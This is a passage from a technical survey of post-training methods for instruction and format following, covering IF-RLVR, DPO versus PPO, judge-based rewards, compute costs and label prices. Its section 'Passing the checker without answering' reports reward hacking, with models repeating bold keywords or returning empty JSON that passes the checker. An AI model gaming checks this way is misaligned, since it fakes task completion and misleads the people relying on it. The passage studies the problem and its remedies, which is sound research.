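Pyatkin and colleagues call their recipe IF-RLVR. They took requests from Tülu 3's SFT data and added constraints of the 25 kinds in IFEval and 29 new kinds, called IFTrain. The IFTrain kinds do not overlap with those in IFBench. They used a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations. Most runs used GRPO with 60,000 to 100,000 prompts and 16 samples per prompt.

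Applying the recipe to Tülu 3 8B after its DPO stage raised the model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. Within IFBench, the format category rose from 35.2% to 64.3%, and word constraints from 7.0% to 48.1%. IFBench's constraints were absent from training, so the model must have learned something more general than the constraints it was trained on.

Pyatkin and colleagues varied one ingredient at a time:

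- **Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.
- **Kinds of constraint.** Adding IFEval's own constraints to IFTrain mainly improved the IFEval score. IFBench depended much less on how many of them the training data included.
- **Ranges.** Some runs trained on a limit of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, and tested on 1 to 20. They did consistently worse than runs with matching ranges. A wider range that included the test range did as well as a matching one, and often better.
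- **Missing categories.** Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or "detectable format", the category that includes JSON and bullet points, made little difference.

The last result doesn't show that a model can learn formats from training on other constraints, because Tülu 3 already scored 94.2% on detectable format before the training began and had little room to improve. The result on ranges is more useful to someone with a schema. It suggests generating training requests with many different field names, list lengths and numerical limits, including the ones the application will use.

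Pyatkin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did best when trained on a mixture of single-turn prompts and requests to rewrite an earlier answer under a new constraint. On IFBench's single-turn prompts, it scored 54.8% after training on the mixture, 45.9% after training on single-turn prompts alone, and 34.7% after training on rewriting requests alone. Training on the mixture also gave slightly better results on the rewriting task than training on either kind alone.

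They also started from base models, with a template that asks the model to reason before answering. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way scored 54.1% on IFBench, nearly ten points more than the Tülu model, which comes from the same base. The lead may be due to the reasoning template as much as to the starting point. A model trained only on constraints also makes a poor general assistant. The Qwen2.5-7B version scored 15.3% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

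### Passing the checker without answering

The Tülu model also became worse at chat. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, while its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

In one failure, the prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, with instructions to write at least 972 words, include several keywords and highlight some sections. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the problem. A checker that tests only the constraints would not penalise this output.

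A schema leaves the same opening. This reply meets every formal requirement of the chickpea request:

```json
{"recipes": [
  {"name": "", "minutes": 5, "ingredients": []},
  {"name": "", "minutes": 5, "ingredients": []}
]}
```

A reply with an empty name and an empty ingredient list passes the checker, because an empty name is still text and an empty list contains no item of the wrong type. If the policy samples such a reply, it receives the same reward as a real recipe. Requiring at least three ingredients would block this reply but not one that lists "a", "b" and "c".

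Researchers later found the same problem in other models. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. After 180 steps, its IFBench score had risen by 16 points, and its median answer length had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and some answers consisted of empty section headings or one phrase repeated at length.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, applied IF-RLVR to five combinations of model and reasoning mode. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. But a language model's average rating of how well the answers dealt with the request, ignoring the constraint, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10.

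Obeying an awkward constraint unavoidably causes some loss of quality. For example, an answer made only of words with a prime number of letters will read worse than an unconstrained one. This could explain much of the 2.05-point fall in ratings on prompts where the model went from failing to passing. But ratings also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the model had passed before training, where it had been able to meet the constraint with a better answer.

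The damage was greatest for word-level constraints, which were initially the hardest for the models. Training on ordinary format requirements may therefore do less damage, but neither study tested a full JSON schema.

### Rewarding quality as well

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy adds a reward model to the checker. An answer that earns any reward from the checker gets a bonus of 1 if the reward model scores it above 7, about the average score, and loses 0.5 otherwise. An answer that earns nothing from the checker gets no bonus.

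| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO, before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward recovered most of the lost chat quality but kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Part of that shortfall may come from the set-up, since the combined run used 8 samples per prompt instead of the usual 16 and its scores come from step 1,100.

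The formula may also be part of the cause. If each constraint is worth 1, an answer that meets two constraints out of three and scores well with the reward model earns 3. One that meets all three but scores below 7 earns 2.5. The bonus can therefore outweigh a broken requirement. Giving the bonus only to answers that pass every check would be safer for strict format adherence.

Yoon and colleagues compared other remedies. The simplest is a stronger KL penalty. Their own method, CALIF, measures how natural the answer would be if the prompt had no constraints, using the average log-probability that the frozen reference model assigns to the answer's tokens given only the request. A string of bold keywords is an unlikely reply to a question about flower prices, so it scores low.

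Rewarding this likelihood directly taught the model to repeat phrases, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. CALIF therefore sets lower and upper limits, usually the likelihoods of two answers that the reference model writes before training, one to the prompt with its constraints and one to the prompt without them. An answer between the limits that meets at least one constraint gets a bonus of 0.1. An answer below the lower limit gets only the checker's reward, and one above the upper limit gets no reward.

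The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning. The IFBench scores are for loose scoring.

| Reward | IFBench | Quality, 1 to 10 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker, KL penalty 50 times stronger | 23.0 | 3.98 | – |
| Checker plus likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

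The stronger KL penalty preserved quality by preventing nearly all learning. CALIF also preserved quality, but kept about a third of the gain here and 43% across all five settings. Yoon and colleagues also tried a bonus based on a language model's rating of each answer. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, ratings were slightly higher than with CALIF, but IFBench scores were two to three points lower.

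In four of the five settings, the CALIF models scored lower than the checker-only models on the format questions of ComplexBench, a broader test of complex instructions. The gap was up to 4.3 points. A developer whose program reads only a few short fields might reasonably prefer training with the checker alone and testing the content separately.

### Mixing in other tasks

When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B model only on constraint prompts, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. When they mixed those prompts with mathematics, code and general chat, the model reached a similar IFEval score and kept a high AlpacaEval score. Constraint prompts made up 29% of the final mixture. A language model scored the chat answers from 0 to 1, which rewarded the policy for continuing to write full replies.

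The mixed run got lower training rewards in each domain than runs trained on that domain alone, but did at least as well on the tests. The extra training reward in the single-domain runs apparently did little to improve test results.

Mixing doesn't fully remove the trade-off. The AlpacaEval score of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct fell from 69.7% after DPO to 59.8% after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models, before and after the reinforcement-learning stage. In all three pairs, the later model met more of IFBench's constraints but gave worse answers to the requests.

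These findings are compatible because, in Olmo 3's mixture, the judge scores chat prompts, while the checker alone determines the reward for prompts with constraints. Including chat prompts can therefore preserve the quality of ordinary conversation without preserving the quality of answers to constrained requests. Adding a quality check for those answers would address the problem more directly.

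### Using a judge where no program can check

Goldstein and colleagues include content among the requirements they check. Each task in their training set, LIFT-Train, is to write a document on a given topic. Most tasks come with an outline, and each section has its own requirements, such as "written in German" or "explains the origins of the tournament". Code checks requirements like the first, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, judges those like the second. Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward and everything else for 90%, so an empty document with perfect headings gets very little reward.

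Training Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks did not shorten its answers the way IFTrain did, because the content requirements prevented it. But its IFBench score rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 16 for IFTrain, while its score on LIFT-Train's companion test rose from 42% to 82%. The model improved mainly at the kind of task it practised, so a developer would have to build such tasks around the required schema.

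*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work in a similar way. Code checks length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges everything else, such as style and content, in one pass. Each check returns 1 if the answer meets all the requirements it covers and 0 if not, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

To get realistic constraints, the team had a language model read existing answers and describe constraints that each one already satisfied, then added these to the original requests. This makes impossible combinations unlikely. The resulting 22,000 prompts average 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints need a judge.

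A preliminary test on pairs of answers supports dividing the checking between code and a judge model, QwQ-32B. When the worse answer broke only a requirement that code can check, code identified it in 61% of pairs and QwQ-32B in 32%. When it broke only a requirement of style or content, code identified it in 13% and QwQ-32B in 48%. The figures can fall below 50%, presumably because a tie counts as an error. QwQ-32B did especially badly on keywords and length, which require counting.

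Peng and colleagues then trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with different parts of the reward removed. The table gives prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval, the third-turn score on Multi-IF, and the share of prompts fully satisfied on CFBench, which covers many kinds of constraint.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for formal requirements, judge for the rest | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
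| Judge for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Judge for style and content only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for formal requirements only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

The full combination did best on IFEval and Multi-IF. Code alone improved both but lowered the CFBench score by four points, much as IF-RLVR raised constraint scores but made chat worse. The weak IFEval result for code alone is little evidence about checkers in general, because code could test less than a quarter of the constraints in this dataset.

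With the full reward, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat quality, rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, whereas IF-RLVR lowered its model's score. However, IF-RLVR started from a model that had already gained its chat skills through DPO, while this one had been through SFT only and had more to gain. The score of a second model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell slightly from 16.6% to 15.5%.

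The quality of the judge also affects the result. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't reason at length, lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 76.9%. A 7-billion-parameter judge that Peng and colleagues trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts gave 80.0%, so a smaller judge can work if it is trained for the task.

For the chickpea request, code would check the schema, and the judge would score whether the recipes use chickpeas and could be cooked. Averaging the two scores would still give half marks to a sensible recipe in broken JSON. Multiplying them, an option that Peng and colleagues mention, would give zero to both that reply and the empty recipes.

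## What each pipeline costs and how it scales

The cost of any pipeline has four parts: labels, models held in GPU memory, text generated during training, and engineering. Peng and colleagues' combined reward raises the cost of training because a judge model has to process every sampled answer.

| Pipeline | Labels | Memory, 8B model | Text generated during training | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
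| SFT | Example answers | 128 GB | None | One training job |
| Rejection sampling | A checker, or preference pairs for a reward model | 128 GB | Several answers per prompt, once per round | Separate sampling and training jobs |
| DPO on a fixed file | Preference pairs | 144 GB | None | One training job, and a new file when the old one goes stale |
| RLHF with PPO | Preference pairs for a reward model | 288 GB | New answers for every batch | Four models, with generation and training in step |
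| Checker-based RL with GRPO | A checker | 128 GB | A new group of answers per prompt for every batch | One model and a checker, with generation and training in step |

The memory figures leave out activations (the intermediate results of each training step) and any extra copies of the model used to generate text. Online DPO needs as much memory as ordinary DPO, but it also requires repeated sampling.

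### Models in memory

A trained parameter takes far more memory than a frozen one. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on splitting training across GPUs, counts 16 bytes per trained parameter with Adam, the usual optimiser: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser's records. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same convention and divides the 12 into a 4-byte high-precision copy of the weight and 8 bytes of optimiser state. A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight.

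For a model with 8 billion parameters:

- SFT trains one model, which takes 8 × 16 = 128 GB.
- DPO adds a frozen reference model, which takes 8 × 2 = 16 GB, for a total of 144 GB.
- PPO trains the policy and a value network, or critic, of the same size (2 × 128 GB). It also holds a frozen reward model and a frozen reference model (2 × 16 GB), for a total of 288 GB.
- GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty trains only the policy and takes 128 GB, the same as SFT. A KL penalty brings back the reference model and raises the total to 144 GB.

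PPO therefore needs at least four 80 GB GPUs and the other methods need two, not counting memory for activations. A smaller critic or reward model reduces the difference. DPO can also train without loading the reference model, because the pairs don't change and the developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces these totals much further. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so an 8B model needs 16 GB plus a little more for the matrices. The same weights also serve as the reference model when the matrices are switched off.

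Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, used LoRA to train a 4B model to write recipes in JSON on one 24 GB consumer graphics card. Memory use peaked at 13.8 GB for DPO, 14.2 GB for GRPO and 22.8 GB for PPO. PPO used 8.6 GB more than GRPO, close to the 8 GB that a second set of 4B weights would occupy. Training took about 9.5 hours with DPO, 11.2 with GRPO and 18.5 with PPO. The PPO figures need caution, because Hu and Wu also write in their limitations section that they have no PPO baseline with LoRA.

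### Compute for one run

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, gives an early comparison of training compute. SFT of the 175B model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second. The PPO stage, which included some further training on pre-training data, took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 12 times as much. Pre-training GPT-3 took far more than either, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

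Counting operations understates the GPU time needed to generate text. A model generates one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory at every step, so most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Ettinger and colleagues pre-trained Olmo 3 32B at about 41% of the GPUs' theoretical arithmetic speed. Their reinforcement-learning system reached about 1%, even after they more than tripled its throughput. InstructGPT's PPO stage probably took more than 12 times as much GPU time as SFT.

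Later comparisons measured time directly. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports about 28 hours on two nodes (servers with several GPUs each) for PPO and about 4 hours on one node for DPO. PPO used 14 times as much machine time, and its average scores were slightly lower, though the team had not tuned it. For a 13B model, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports three days for PPO, nine hours for DPO and roughly ten hours for training the reward model. When training Llama 3, Meta also found that DPO needed less compute than PPO.

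More training is not always worth the cost. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* extended its best PPO run beyond one pass over the prompts, and the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising. But the IFEval score had peaked halfway through the first pass, so a developer who cared only about IFEval could have stopped there.

### Answer length

The amount of text to generate is the number of prompts times the samples per prompt times the average answer length. A reply to the chickpea request takes roughly 100 tokens, so 16 samples take about 1,600 tokens. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer would generate 160,000 tokens for the same prompt.

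The table shows the resulting costs for whole runs, in rounded figures. It assumes $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for H100s.

| Run | GPUs and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-RLVR, 7B and 8B models | 8 for about a day | 192 | $400 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, RL | 72 for 6 days | 10,400 | $21,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, one SFT run | 256 for 36 hours | 9,200 | $18,000 |
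| Olmo 3 32B Think, one DPO run | 64 for up to 18 hours | up to 1,150 | up to $2,300 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think, RL | 224 for 5 days | 26,900 | $54,000 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think, further RL | 224 for 21 days | 112,900 | $226,000 |

(The GPU counts for the 7B run and the five-day run assume eight GPUs in each of the nodes that Ettinger and colleagues list.)

The runs in the first two rows both used forms of GRPO on models of about the same size, but one cost about 54 times as much as the other. Pyatkin and colleagues capped most answers at 2,048 tokens and scored them with short Python functions. Ettinger and colleagues let Olmo 3's answers run to 32,000 tokens, with an average above 10,000. Answer length is the largest difference the two papers document, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, because the runs also differed in their tasks and probably in how many answers they sampled.

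Switching between PPO and GRPO changes the cost much less. *ReDiPPO* (2026) compares PPO with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no critic, on two 4B Qwen3 models. The critic added 27% to the average training time for the Instruct model, bringing it to 1,840 seconds. For the Thinking model, which reasons at length, it added 21%, bringing the time to 9,629 seconds. (The two models ran on different compute configurations, so the fivefold difference between them is only a rough sign of what reasoning costs.)

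Model size can affect training time less than the amount of text does. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO runs on 64 H100s took 61 hours for a 0.8B model and 90 hours for a 9B model, about 50% longer for eleven times as many parameters. In closely related runs, doubling the number of sampled answers raised the time from 61 to 119 hours for the small model and from 93 to 173 hours for the large one.

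The contrast is even greater in industrial training. Lambert shows data from Microsoft AI on a million sampled attempts from one day of a production run. The median attempt took 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model worked through 249 turns. Lambert also cites an estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning now take 55% of the combined compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 5% in early 2024. Reinforcement learning has a reputation for being expensive because of figures like these, and the reputation is accurate for hour-long coding tasks, but the cost of training a model to write a short JSON object is closer to that of the $400 run.

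However, reasoning tokens count towards the length. If the model generates 10,000 of them before a 100-token object, each sample costs about as much as one in Olmo 3's run. A developer whose application doesn't need reasoning should turn it off during training too.

### How each method scales

Rejection sampling is the easiest to spread over many machines. Each prompt is independent, so the developer can sample on whatever GPUs are free, including older or slower ones, and collect the answers at the end of the round. A machine that crashes loses only its own share of the work. The main limit is that the number of samples needed grows rapidly for hard prompts.

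DPO can reuse the same preference pairs across many training runs, so a developer can try ten learning rates without generating new text. This saving lasts only while the pairs still resemble the model's output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual standard as data from the current family of models, which is looser than requiring data from the exact policy being trained.

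Human labels make it harder to keep the pairs up to date. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a typical contract delivers the labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and teams expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Data that a team can't feed straight into its pipeline is often out of date before anyone uses it. With a checker, the developer can sample and label a new file whenever the model changes.

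Reinforcement learning is harder to scale because some GPUs generate answers while others, called the learner, update the weights. The learner needs answers from a recent version of the model, and the generating GPUs need the latest weights, so a delay on either side can hold up the other. In a representative Olmo 3 run, generation took the whole of each step, about 1,000 seconds, while the learner needed only 125 seconds. Adding GPUs to the learner would not have sped up the run until generation was eight times as fast.

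Ettinger and colleagues estimate that they used about 5 times as much compute for generation as for learning on the 32B model, and about 14 times as much on the 7B model. For the 7B model, seven nodes generated text while two ran the learner, which was idle 75% of the time, so the ratio is 7/(2 × 0.25) = 14. The 32B model used 20 nodes for generation and 8 for the learner, which gives a ratio of 10 if the learner was also idle 75% of the time. Either it was idle only half the time, or the estimate of 5 is too low.

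Much of the waste came from uneven answer lengths. In static batching, a GPU can't start the next batch of answers until it finishes the longest answer in the current one. The wasted share is the maximum length minus the average, divided by the maximum. With a maximum of 32,000 tokens and an average of 14,628, static batching would waste up to 54% of the generation compute. Continuous batching avoids this by starting a new answer as soon as any answer ends.

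The team also stopped pausing generation to load new weights. These in-flight updates change the weights while the model is partway through an answer, so the start and end of that answer can come from different versions of the policy. This makes the data slightly less on-policy, but Ettinger and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. The table shows the throughput after each improvement.

| Reinforcement-learning system | Tokens per second |
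|---|---|
| OLMo 2's original system | 881 |
| With continuous batching | 975 |
| With better threading as well | 1,358 |
| With in-flight updates as well | 2,949 |

An Olmo 3 7B run took about 15 days on an early version of the new system. When the team repeated it on a later version, it took 6 days and gave similar results. A team with less engineering skill might have had to pay for the full 15 days of computing time.

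Short outputs need less of this work. If replies to the chickpea request average 100 tokens and the longest has 120, static batching wastes a sixth of the generation compute, and the GPUs wait only briefly for the last reply.

### Repeated runs and evaluation

The price of one run doesn't include the runs a developer makes to find good settings. For Olmo 3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT at four learning rates in parallel, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. They also lost at least a day to stability problems in their first reinforcement-learning runs.

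DPO needs tuning too. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 1,578 H100 GPU-hours of training and 500 of evaluation for one series of experiments on Qwen3-8B. That is about eleven times the GPU-hours of an average IF-RLVR run. The experiments were designed to map the effect of the settings, so an ordinary developer would make far fewer runs. Still, a few dozen runs of a method that needs little compute per run can easily use more GPU-hours than a single run of a more compute-intensive method.

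Evaluation made up about 29% of that study's reported compute, and for the 0.6B model it took more GPU time than training (410 hours versus 234). Some of that evaluation used judge models and general benchmarks. Testing one output format takes much less compute, because the answers are short and a checker can score them. The developer still needs a few general benchmarks to catch damage to other skills.

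### The price of a label

As of 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a judgement from a leading AI model at under $0.01. Labelling ten thousand pairs would cost at least $10,000 by hand and less than $100 with a model. New buyers may not be able to start that small, since Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that a typical contract is about $500,000.

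The price depends heavily on the task:

- **Simple labels.** *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label for detecting hate speech in TikTok comments.
- **Crowd work with quality control.** In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers judged whether "they" was singular or plural. They cost $41 per 100 examples, but $93 per 100 usable ones once the researchers had discarded unreliable workers.
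- **Expert judgement.** *JudgmentBench* (2026) values 3,069 judgements by lawyers at $48,500, or about $16 each.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.06 from an AI model and $0.67 from a human. The human figure was based on a commercial price per word and left out the cost of training annotators. AI labels have probably become cheaper since then.

Paid human labels aren't always consistent. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons to save money. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes human labels as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI labels as consistent but biased. That consistency doesn't help with format if the AI judge always misses the same error, such as a missing comma.

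Judges cost more in reinforcement learning, where they score every sample. One pass over 60,000 prompts with 16 samples each requires 960,000 judgements. At a cent each, these would cost $9,600, many times the compute cost of the IF-RLVR run. A self-hosted judge avoids the fee but occupies GPUs. In RLHF, the developer pays for labels once to train the reward model, which can then score any number of samples for the cost of running it.

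A checker takes even less time. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured, running 960,000 checks one after another would take 40 minutes with their Python functions and 11 days with GPT-4o.

Most other uses of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards still need people to supply correct answers. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, describe a model that learned to write database queries with $360 of compute. They estimate that its 600 annotated examples would have cost about $60,000, assuming $100 per example. That price may be far too high, but even at $10 per example the data would cost about 17 times as much as the compute.

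Format training avoids that expense because the schema defines what counts as correct. Lambert notes that a label is free when code can check the constraint. The developer still has to spend time writing and testing the checker, but one who has measured the model's format failures has already done that work.

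## Comparisons on written constraints

Reinforcement learning is worth its extra cost only if the model follows instructions better as a result. Several teams have each trained one starting model in two or more ways and tested how well the resulting models keep to written constraints, such as word limits, required keywords and layout. These comparisons are better evidence than the scores of finished models, because model size and base training stay the same.

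### RLHF against DPO in 2024

Three comparisons of PPO with DPO date from 2024, and at first sight they contradict each other.

The most detailed comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, with both algorithms on each of five preference datasets. PPO's reward model was trained on the same preference pairs that DPO used. On average, PPO scored 0.7 points higher overall. Its lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3 points), and was 0.1 points in instruction following.

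Despite that near-tie, DPO probably did better than PPO on IFEval, the only one of the three instruction-following tests that a program scores. The category averages IFEval, with loose scoring, and two versions of AlpacaEval, where a language model judges chat quality. PPO tended to do better on both versions of AlpacaEval, and led by 3.4 points on the second. If the three tests count equally, the three differences must add up to about 0.3 points, so PPO must have been roughly 3 points behind DPO on IFEval, or further behind if it also led on the first AlpacaEval.

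Meta's findings with Llama 3 are consistent with this. The team tried PPO and found that DPO performed better, especially on IFEval, but published no scores for the comparison.

Yan and colleagues got the opposite result with Baichuan2-33B. They tested it on two in-house prompt sets, one for poems with a fixed form and one for slogans. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Requirement | Before | DPO | PPO |
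|---|---|---|---|
| Poem: number of rows | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Poem: words per row | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Poem: rhythm | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Poem: tone pattern | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Poem: title | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Slogan: word count | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Slogan: content | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

PPO leads DPO on six of the seven measures, and DPO is slightly ahead on the other, the number of rows. The two algorithms are within 0.04 of each other on requirements that are simple counts. The gap is wider for the title, which PPO got right every time and DPO about three times in four.

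Differences in the preference data used to train the reward models could explain much of the disagreement. A reward model trained on general chat preferences barely lowers its score for a single broken requirement, so PPO mostly optimizes for chat quality, and IFEval scores can fall, as they did late in the extended PPO run in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. A missing title is a more obvious flaw in a poem. If the preference pairs for Baichuan's poems depended partly on form, its reward model could have learned to score form. This is a guess, but it fits the scores.

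The DPO data also differed in how recent it was. Meta trained mainly on recent pairs from its best models of earlier rounds, which gave DPO some of the advantage that PPO gets from sampling during training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used pairs from public datasets, with responses written by people or other models.

The choice of preference data mattered more than the choice between PPO and DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports DPO runs on 14 datasets, with instruction-following scores ranging from 43.4 to 52.8, compared with 44.2 before training. That is a range of 9.4 points, while the largest gap between PPO and DPO on any one dataset was 1.6 points.

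These results are two years old and come from models that few people would still choose. In a later test, Malik and colleagues found that PPO with good reward models performed close to the DPO version of Tülu 3, which doesn't suggest that PPO has since pulled ahead of DPO.

### Checker-based RL against DPO

Reinforcement learning does much better when a checker supplies the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues ran GRPO and DPO with the same checking functions and the same prompts, each of which had up to five constraints. For DPO, they sampled answers from five other models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 72B. Each pair contained one answer that met every constraint and another that broke at least one. This gave 31,751 prompts.

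They did this twice, starting once from Tülu 3 8B after its SFT stage and once after its original DPO stage. The "before" scores come from a separate evaluation in the same paper and may not be strictly comparable.

| Starting model | Test | Before | DPO on constraint pairs | GRPO with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
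| Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO's lead of 9 to 10 points on IFEval is about four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its leads of 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench are both smaller than the standard error of about 3.6. GRPO clearly taught the familiar kinds of constraint better, but these runs aren't enough to tell whether the same is true of unfamiliar ones.

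For someone with one fixed schema, the IFEval result is again the more relevant.

But the two runs differed in more than the algorithm. GRPO trained on fresh answers from the policy itself throughout the run, while DPO trained on a fixed set of answers from other models. GRPO could also learn from a whole group of attempts at each prompt, while DPO had only one pair. The table therefore compares two complete procedures, which is what a developer choosing between them off the shelf needs, but it doesn't show that the DPO loss itself caused the weaker results.

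The setting of β raises a further doubt, because Pyatkin and colleagues used 5 and Meta used 0.1. In the standard loss, a β of 5 keeps the policy very close to the reference model. The loss on a pair drops from 0.69 to 0.31 once the two log-probabilities have moved apart by 0.2, whereas Meta's setting requires a gap of 10. If the training code averages the log-probabilities over tokens instead of adding them up, a β of 5 is much less restrictive, because a 200-token answer would need a total gap of 40 for the same drop in loss.

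The comparison also favored DPO in one way. It included only prompts for which at least one of the five models had produced a flawless answer, because DPO needs such an answer to form a preference pair. GRPO can train on prompts that no model has solved beforehand, although the policy has to pass them occasionally during training. The same team's best GRPO run from the same DPO checkpoint reached 92.2% on IFEval and 44.6% on IFBench. Its IFBench score is 14 points above that of the GRPO run in the matched comparison, a much larger gap than the one between GRPO and DPO. The harder prompts may explain part of this gap, though other settings probably changed as well.

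This limitation matters less for ordinary formats. At least one available model will almost always produce a correct chickpea object, so a developer can get a pair for nearly every request of that kind.

### Scores after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI trained two generations of its models with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence, and tested them after each stage. The Tülu 3 scores below come from Pyatkin and colleagues, and the Olmo 3 scores from Ettinger and colleagues.

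| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, IFBench | 20.7 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

The gains on IFEval came from different stages in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 7B Think, although the same institute used the same three stages in the same order for both. In Tülu 3, DPO added 8.3 points and reinforcement learning added 1.3. In Olmo 3 7B Think, DPO lowered the score by 2 points, which is within sampling error, and reinforcement learning added 12.3. The Tülu 3 results alone therefore don't show that a developer could drop reinforcement learning.

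The most likely reason is the training data in each stage. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning covered mathematics as well as constraints, and it raised the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 84.3% to 87.6%. Pyatkin and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks to the same DPO checkpoint, but trained it on constraints alone. IFEval rose by 11.1 points, compared with 1.3 in Tülu 3. The small gain in Tülu 3 therefore does not show that the method had reached its limit.

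Ettinger and colleagues instead designed the preference pairs for Olmo 3's DPO stage to extend the model's reasoning beyond what SFT could provide. There is no particular reason to expect this training to improve how well the model keeps to word limits or uses bullet points when required.

More reinforcement learning can further improve how well a model follows written constraints. The institute trained its 32B Think model for another 21 days to make Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which scores 93.8% on IFEval and 68.1% on IFBench. Qwen 3 32B, which is about equally good at mathematics, scores 86.5% and 37.3%.

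A few other models in the same evaluation suggest that this skill doesn't come free with better reasoning.

| Model | MATH | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 96.2 | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 95.4 | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 92.6 | 78.7 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | 49.2 | 85.8 | 36.4 |

The distilled DeepSeek model solves nearly twice as many of the mathematics problems as OLMo 2 but is considerably worse at following constraints. These models differ in almost every respect, so the table can't show which part of the training was responsible. Olmo's lead on IFBench also calls for a little caution, because the Allen Institute built that test and included constraint prompts in Olmo's reinforcement learning. The constraints in training were different from those in the test, but the task had the same form.

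### Whether DPO helps before reinforcement learning

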